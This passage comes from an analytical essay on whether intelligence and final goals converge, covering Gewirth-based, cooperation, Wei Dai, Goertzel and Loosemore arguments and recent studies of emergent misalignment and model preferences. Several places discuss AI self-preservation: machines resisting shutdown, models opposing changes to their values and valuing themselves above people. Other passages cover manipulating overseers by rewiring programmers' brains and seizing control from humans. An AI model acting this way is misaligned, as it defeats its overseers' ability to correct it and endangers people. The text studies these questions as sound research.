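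He also repeated Yudkowsky's warning against generalising about all possible minds. That warning is a bigger problem for defenders of convergence than for Bostrom, who claims only that a suitable mind is possible for each goal.

### Kornai's argument from agency

András Kornai, of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, made the kind of general claim that Müller was wary of. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) hoped to bind machines to a moral principle with a guarantee as strong as a mathematical proof, such as the proof that no machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass. He used an argument from Alan Gewirth's book *Reason and Morality* (1978).

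The argument is addressed to anyone who acts for purposes and can reason about them. With some intermediate steps left out, it asks such an agent to accept the following:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good by my own standard.
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to act for purposes at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, which others ought to respect.
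6. Other agents have the same right, since I claim mine because I am an agent.
7. Every agent therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth concluded that agents must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own, and that an agent who denies this contradicts itself.

A paperclip-making machine could accept much of this argument. It acts for a purpose, it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, and it can't make any if someone switches it off. Kornai observed that Omohundro and Bostrom had reached similar conclusions about what agents need. But the machine can try to stop people from switching it off without thinking that they would wrong it by doing so, just as a chess player who wants to keep the queen doesn't think the opponent has a duty to leave it alone. Sceptics who deny that such rights exist therefore reject the inference from needing freedom to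 having a right to it.

Other critics accept that the agent claims a right for itself but deny that it must grant one to anyone else. The machine might say that people ought not to interfere with it because interference would mean fewer paperclips, but that reason gives people no right against interference by the machine. Gewirth defended both steps at length, but he has to show that the machine must claim its right *as an agent*, not as a maker of paperclips.

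Kornai quoted two philosophers who rejected Gewirth's whole project. E. J. Bond complained in 1980 that Gewirth had turned wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai welcomed that description, because if wickedness is incompetence, more competent machines will restrain less competent ones. Kai Nielsen wrote in 1984 that the central claim "just has to be wrong", and that what remained was to find the mistake. Nielsen was expressing confidence that the claim was wrong, which does not by itself refute it.

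Kornai's conclusion depended on someone proving the argument formally, and he only outlined how to begin. In 2018, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded a version of the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. Such a check can show that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it can't make a machine accept a premise that links the machine's needs to what others owe it.

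Kornai acknowledged that even a flawless proof of Gewirth's principle would leave difficulties. A machine might not recognise people as agents, just as few people worry about using earthworms as bait. It might also accept the proof but not act on it. Kornai cited Robert Nozick's point that someone who doesn't mind being called irrational can ignore a compelling argument. To deal with this, he hoped for a further theorem that no system of reasoning could prove more than its rivals unless it also proved Gewirth's principle. Machines that respected the principle would then have a competitive advantage. He offered no proof, and it is hard to see why rejecting the principle would make a system worse at physics.

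He also pointed out that criminality and measured intelligence are negatively correlated in people. Armstrong had opened his published paper with a list of eminent scientists as evidence for the other side. Their ethics ranged from Darwin's humanitarianism to the evil of Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Neither observation settles much, since intelligent people might avoid crime because they have better ways to get what they want, and a few monstrous scientists are compatible with a moderate correlation.

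### Cooperation, pain and pleasure

Mark Waser proposed in 2008 that ethics could arise from cooperation. Armstrong described him as holding that certain moralities are attractors, meaning that any AI that starts under mild constraints will tend towards them. The idea is that agents with different goals often achieve more together, and that rules which sustain cooperation resemble ordinary morality.

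A commenter on Armstrong's draft gave an engineering version of the idea. A large AI might consist of many parts that communicate with a delay, and under some goal systems those parts might work against one another. If only a few goal systems prevented this, an efficient AI might need something like human morality.

This could explain why a machine's parts treat one another well, or why the machine treats its partners well while it needs them. As Armstrong noted, an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose.

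David Pearce, a philosopher who advocates the abolition of suffering, argued that a paperclip maximiser would lack a kind of knowledge. On his view, fully understanding agony requires knowing what it feels like, which includes feeling an urgency to make it stop. A mind that grasped everyone's pain as vividly as its own would therefore be as unable to ignore a stranger's burn as its own. Unlike the general appeal to moral truth, this argument gives a reason why one kind of knowledge would motivate action. But a machine might predict and control people without knowing what their pain feels like. Pearce would say that such a machine was not fully intelligent, but it could still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

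Jonatas Müller (not the Müller who organised the Oxford meeting) expected superintelligences to converge on hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Armstrong cited him as an example of someone who assumes all agents will arrive at one particular theory of ethics.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai raised a subtler objection about philosophical ability in the comments on the draft of *General purpose intelligence*. Dai meant roughly the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalise. If a machine needs this ability to improve itself enough to become superintelligent, and the ability also reliably leads any agent to the same goal, then no one can build a superintelligence with a different goal.

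Armstrong agreed that nobody knew enough about the nature of philosophy to rule this out, but he thought nobody knew enough to call it likely either. He claimed only that convergence was very unlikely. Dai thought even that was too strong. Dai's hypothesis would predict many of the consequences of denying the thesis that Armstrong had listed as incredible.

Armstrong then asked Dai to replace "philosophical ability" with "mathematical ability". He thought it sounded arbitrary to claim that the mathematics needed for self-improvement also gives every agent the same goal, and he asked why philosophy should be different. He said he was asking seriously, as he sensed this step in most arguments against the thesis and had never understood it.

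Dai's answer compared choosing goals to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions, since both are about what an agent ought to do. People can improve their decision theories through philosophical reasoning, and they tend to choose their goals that way too. Animals and the AI programs of the time did neither, so one ability might be responsible for both. Dai acknowledged that this left open whether the ability would lead everyone to the same goal, but suggested how it could. Philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and a perfect philosopher might conclude that every goal except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary.

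Another commenter gave the usual reason for protecting a goal, which is that avoiding arbitrariness would not help an agent achieve the goal it already had. Dai replied that if philosophy could not change an agent's goal, it would not change the agent's decision theory either, and that this might limit the agent's power. The commenter disagreed, saying that an agent could switch decision theories whenever it foresaw that doing so would serve its goal.

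Dai thought that such an agent would get stuck partway. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows why. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that always contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause takes both boxes, because their contents are already fixed, and almost always gets only $1,000. But if the agent hears about the game before the predictor studies it, it has a reason to change itself into an agent that takes only the closed box, since the change will cause the predictor to put in the million.

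But the agent has no such reason when the predictor studied it *before* the change. Nothing it does now can cause a different prediction, so under its new rule it will still take both boxes in those cases. The new rule is better by the agent's old standard but keeps part of the old flaw. Dai thinks philosophical reasoning could lead the agent to a better theory.

The example shows that self-improvement guided only by an agent's present rule can fail to reach a rule that earns more. It doesn't show that the difference would matter much outside such games. A machine could design better computers without the better rule. Human designers might also work out that rule themselves and install it, in which case the machine would not need the philosophical ability to find it. Dai's hypothesis is more credible if self-improvement keeps raising new philosophical problems that the designers have not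 solved.

Dai also questioned whether agents usually have definite goals to protect. If evolution nearly always produces creatures with values as vague as people's, philosophy might be the only way they acquire definite goals. This is the best part of the objection, because an agent that is still deciding what it wants has no definite goal to protect. But the objection is incomplete without a reason why different agents would decide on the same goals.

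Armstrong gave three replies to an earlier essay in which Dai discussed progress in philosophy. He argued first that even if some philosophical methods are objectively worse than others, there need not be a best one, just as the existence of contradictory mathematical axioms doesn't imply that there is a best set of axioms. Second, he said that much philosophical progress consists of working out what assumptions imply. Third, all philosophical progress seemed to him to be about making better decisions given a goal, rather than choosing better goals. He still called Dai's case "at least an argument" and counted it as a little evidence for convergence.

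The published paper still calls convergence "very unlikely" and does not discuss philosophical ability. Armstrong thought anyone proposing a link between skill and goals must explain it before it deserves much weight. Dai thought people understand philosophy too poorly to give the link so little weight. Dai seems right that "very unlikely" is too confident, but that is no reason for a designer to expect convergence.

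### Learning goals and reflecting on them

Steve Petersen developed a related idea in "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017). Human-friendly goals are too complicated to write down in full, so a machine may have to learn its final goals. Petersen argued that learning them amounts to reasoning about them. A superintelligence would also see no sharp line between its own goals and those of other agents, so its reasoning might be ethical. The argument applies to machines that must learn complex goals. A machine with the simple goal of counting paperclips could skip that reasoning, so the possibility claim holds even if Petersen is right.

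Vincent Müller returned to the subject with Michael Cannon in "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?" (2021). They objected that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass people and escape their control requires *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental* intelligence. If a machine can't question its goals, it lacks an ability people have, so there is little reason to expect it to outmatch them at everything. There is also little reason to expect a machine that can question its goals to keep making paperclips.

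Olle Häggström replied later in 2021 that a machine could reflect on its goals and still keep them. It could study moral philosophy, consider devoting itself to human welfare, and reject the idea because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. This answers the charge of ambiguity, since the same machine has both general intelligence and a strange goal. The reply applies only to a machine that judges its options by a goal it already has, so it does not cover the undecided agents Dai described.

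The danger also does not require general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense. A machine unable to question its goals could still be better than people at strategy, persuasion and engineering, the abilities it would need to take control from them.

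## Goertzel and Loosemore on the goals real AI systems would have

Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, AI researchers who wanted to build AGI, doubted that working systems would have the goals that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Goertzel thought that real systems would probably drift away from goals like making paperclips. Loosemore thought that a machine which followed its instructions to an absurd result would be too confused to be dangerous. Neither man's argument depended on a superintelligence discovering moral truths.

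### The Mickey Mouse goal

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, criticised the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel couldn't find the argument for this set out clearly anywhere, so he assembled it himself. His list of its premises, which appears in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, included the claims that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably be unfriendly and that an AGI could improve itself too fast for people to stop it. He agreed that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them.

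Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, began a written exchange with Goertzel in January 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the two started from similar definitions of intelligence. Goertzel's was "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which does not restrict what those goals are. By that definition, a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be highly intelligent. But Goertzel also felt this was a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted an account of intelligence that would explain why.

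Muehlhauser replied that the goal might be stupid by Goertzel's standards, but that this didn't make the machine any worse at achieving it, so "stupid" here was not the opposite of "intelligent" in either man's sense. He then rephrased his question, asking whether a machine far better than humans at achieving goals would decide to give up this one. He thought this unlikely because, as Omohundro had argued, giving up a goal is usually a bad way to achieve it.

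In March, Goertzel answered that such a machine might be impossible. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with other mental processes, so a real system would run partly on processes that no explicit goal controls. A person who has resolved to write a novel still spends most of the day on unrelated habits, and those habits can gradually change what the person wants. Goertzel suspected that intelligent systems would naturally drift away from some goals and towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but pointed out that the institute had none for the opposite view.

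Pursuing explicit goals takes resources, which is a good reason to expect a system's goals to drift somewhat, but it doesn't show which goals the system would end up with. Goertzel roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a system would be very unlikely to arrive at if it could revise its goals as it learned from the world. But such a system would also be very unlikely to arrive at almost any other specific goal named in advance, including a good one.

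### The Interdependency Thesis

In April, the discussion turned to Bostrom's paper. Goertzel accepted that the orthogonality thesis might be true, but asked who cares about possibility "in principle". He proposed an Interdependency Thesis instead: "Intelligence and final goals are in practice highly and subtly interdependent." On this view, learning how intelligent a real system is should change one's estimate of its goals.

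This claim is about which goals are likely, so it doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim about which goals are possible. Similarly, a very short person could play professional basketball, but someone who learns that a stranger plays professionally should still expect the stranger to be tall.

Goertzel also objected that Bostrom gave no evidence that a superintelligence devoted to pi would be easier to build than one devoted to human welfare. He gave little support for his own suggestion that a superintelligence connected to the real world would probably end up with some less idiotic goal. His reason was that calculating pi doesn't require superintelligence. But a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits as possible can always use better computers and more energy, so it has plenty of use for intelligence. Goertzel did not explain what would replace this goal.

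Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about instrumental goals. Goertzel accepted that resources help with many final goals, but thought Bostrom had to assume something like natural selection to conclude that many agents would pursue them. Muehlhauser replied that planning is enough, since an agent that works out how to achieve its goal will notice that resources help. This is true of agents that plan in this way, but Goertzel's more basic doubt was whether a superintelligence would be such an agent. He compared calling it an "optimizer" to a dog calling a human an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but misses most of what people do.

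### A design that keeps its goals

Goertzel had nevertheless designed a system to prevent drift. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) describes a structure that could be wrapped around many kinds of AGI. One part searches for better versions of the program that runs the system, and another estimates how well each version would achieve the original goal. The system adopts a new version only if its estimate is higher than the current version's. Goertzel argued informally that such a system might keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. In the dialogue, he said it was unclear whether anyone could ever build it.

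GOLEM fits the Interdependency Thesis well enough. If a system needs a special and perhaps impractical design to keep its goal, most real systems may not keep theirs. GOLEM is harder to reconcile with Goertzel's intuition that a superintelligence devoted to Mickey Mouse is impossible. A GOLEM that compares new versions of itself by how much they help people could instead compare them by how many images of Mickey Mouse they produce. To rule that out, Goertzel would have to show that this goal makes the design fail.

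In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel looked for ways to let a system rewrite itself while keeping its goals stable or letting them change only in a controlled way. In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), he asked what would happen if someone deleted the statement of a goal from a mind. He wrote that an honest person's memories and habits would probably restore the value of honesty, but that in most present AI systems nothing would restore it. A language model can pursue the opposite of its prompt just as easily, unless some guardrail stops it, and developers can replace the reward in reinforcement learning without changing the network. This is close to Armstrong's picture of a machine with a replaceable utility function.

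Goertzel's newer proposal is to build systems that repair their goals after damage. The goal survives only if repair keeps up with the damage. Suppose that repair halves a system's distance from its goal, and each round of damage and self-modification adds at most 1. A system that starts at distance 2 goes to 1 after repair and returns to at most 2 after the next round, so its distance never exceeds 2. If repair instead removes a fixed 0.5 each time and each round adds 1, the distance grows without limit, even though each change looks small.

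This makes the worry about drift precise, but the condition applies to any goal. A system could recover a desire for paperclips as reliably as a commitment to honesty, and Goertzel asked whether persistence is goodness or "just stubbornness". He had worked out the mathematics but had not yet measured how well a working system's goals recover.

### Who builds the machines, and who has to prove what

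Goertzel had offered mostly intuition for his thesis, but a LessWrong member supplied an argument for it in the comments on the draft of *General purpose intelligence*. The member argued that people will have to build a superintelligence, and they build what they want and can use, so it will not be a random sample from all possible minds. Markets will favour machines that make profits, and culture will favour machines with humanlike goals. Another commenter added that an AI that learns from human culture will also learn which goals people consider stupid.

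This is a good reason to expect real systems to have a narrow range of goals. But the range would be narrow because of what the builders want, not because of how intelligent the machine is, and the argument assumes that builders mostly get what they aim for. The goals would not necessarily be good either, since a machine that maximises profit could do a great deal of harm.

Another member replied that the burden of proof lies on whoever infers goals from intelligence. They argued that nobody knew which goals go with an enormous ability to achieve goals, so there was no reason to think that this ability alone made a machine's goals better or worse. They also thought Bostrom's supporters had made a tactical mistake by naming a thesis of their own, because this made the burden of proof seem to be theirs. The member accepted the point about builders as a legitimate specific argument, but thought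 it did not support the claim that a superintelligence would reject a goal for being stupid.

Anyone who says a superintelligence will almost certainly be hostile has the same burden. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes how people slide into this claim. They start from the possibility claim, which is easy to defend, and move to the claim that there is a substantial chance of harmful AI. Some go on to assume that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. If few possible goals are compatible with human survival, a machine with a randomly drawn goal would almost certainly be a disaster, but the possibility claim doesn't imply that anyone draws goals at random.

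The essay's author ran a poll to see how common the confusion was, and 14 of 16 people chose the answer that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly mattered, but the results suggest that people who use the term don't agree on what it means.

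### Loosemore's incoherent superintelligence

In November 2012, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore answered in an essay called "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence". He argued that a machine unable to tell the difference between pleasing people and drugging them would misunderstand many other things too, such as what happens if it sends a million amps through its own circuits. He concluded that such a machine would never become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

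Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, shifted the argument from ignorance to incoherence. He asked readers to imagine the following:

1. A superintelligence concludes that its instruction to make people happy requires dopamine drips.
2. Its programmers tell it that this is not what they meant and that its reasoning must have gone wrong.
3. It knows that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short.
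4. It goes ahead anyway, as though its conclusion could not be mistaken.

Loosemore called the assumption behind the last step the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it weren't would contain a flagrant contradiction, and he expected the machine to notice this and redesign itself. In the 2014 abstract, he predicted that it would "make itself safe". *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, another version of the paper, predicts only that the machine would become less unstable and probably safer.

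He thought people took the drip scenario seriously because they imagined AI as a logic engine with its goals written out as statements. He proposed "swarm relaxation" instead, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single statement would control such a system, so one badly worded goal could not ruin it. He said that nobody had built a logic engine with general intelligence, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were all swarm relaxation systems.

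Rob Bensinger replied to the 2012 essay on LessWrong in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, probably better than they did, but argued that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. The programmers have to give the machine its first goals while it is still too simple to understand their intentions, and while they don't fully understand human values either. By the time it can see their mistake, it will judge any correction by the mistaken goals.

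Loosemore complained that this missed his point. In the scenario he was attacking, the machine really has the goal of making people happy, and that goal includes checking its plans against what people mean by happiness. A commenter answered that the machine never had that goal, and that its programmers had given it a different one, which produced the same behaviour until the machine became more capable.

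Bensinger's distinction exposes a gap in the 2014 argument. A machine that knows it is fallible should doubt whether dopamine drips will achieve its goal, but it doesn't follow that it should doubt the goal itself. If the goal is to raise a number that measures smiles, the programmers' protest is evidence that they wrote the wrong goal, but not that drips will fail to raise the number. Similarly, people who use contraception may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, yet they can coherently satisfy it without having children. Unlike the programmers, evolution had no intentions, but knowing the programmers' intentions gives a machine a reason to change only if it cares about them.

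Loosemore's argument about checking was stronger. Yudkowsky had suggested that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of its plans. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. If the rule forbids acting without permission, the machine wouldn't. But Yudkowsky's example was a rule to *maximise* the programmers' satisfaction, which does reward rewiring them. So the disagreement is about whether programmers can write the right rule and make the machine follow it, and Loosemore's appeal to coherence doesn't settle that.

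A machine clever enough to fool everyone would have a rich concept of happiness, yet Bensinger assumed that its goal would use a much cruder one, because programmers must specify the goal first. That looks less inevitable now, because language models understand ordinary instructions long before they are superintelligent, and developers can train them to act on that understanding, although the training can still go wrong.

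### Evidence from trained models

Today's language models are neural networks with no written list of final goals at their core. They are much closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logic engine, though they don't work exactly as he described. If designs of that general kind were naturally safe, language models should be too.

In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

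In one control that bears directly on Loosemore's argument, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly hostile. So the effect of the training depended on the apparent intention behind the code, a sensitivity to context of the kind Loosemore expected. But in the first copy this sensitivity seems to have made the model broadly hostile, as if it had learned to be malicious in general.

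Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI followed this up in "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They found a pattern of internal activity, which they associated with a "toxic persona", that strongly controlled the effect. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour. So little training is unlikely to have changed the model's intelligence much, so the two studies count against the idea that a given level of ability brings a fixed set of values. They also show that designers can't always change one tendency without changing others.

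Neither study shows what the models' final goals were, or whether they had any. A model might give hostile answers because it has the goal of harming people, or because it is continuing the kind of text a malicious character would write. Armstrong's informal test for a goal is whether an agent brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points, and applying it would require watching the model act in many situations.

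Mantas Mazeika and colleagues addressed the question of convergence more directly in "Utility Engineering" (2025). They had models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and looked for a single scale of value that would explain the choices. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1% of the time. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge had preferences more similar to one another's and were more opposed to having their values changed.

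This is roughly what the Interdependency Thesis predicts, and it is the best evidence here for Goertzel. But developers train their models on much of the same text and correct them in similar ways, so something other than intelligence could be making the models more alike. A proper test of Goertzel's thesis would vary a model's ability while keeping its data and safety training the same. The shared preferences were not reassuring, since some models valued human lives differently depending on nationality, and some valued themselves above some people. The researchers could also alter a model's preferences with further training, which suggests that its abilities had not fixed them. A model's choice between two described outcomes also may not predict what it would do if it could bring one of them about.
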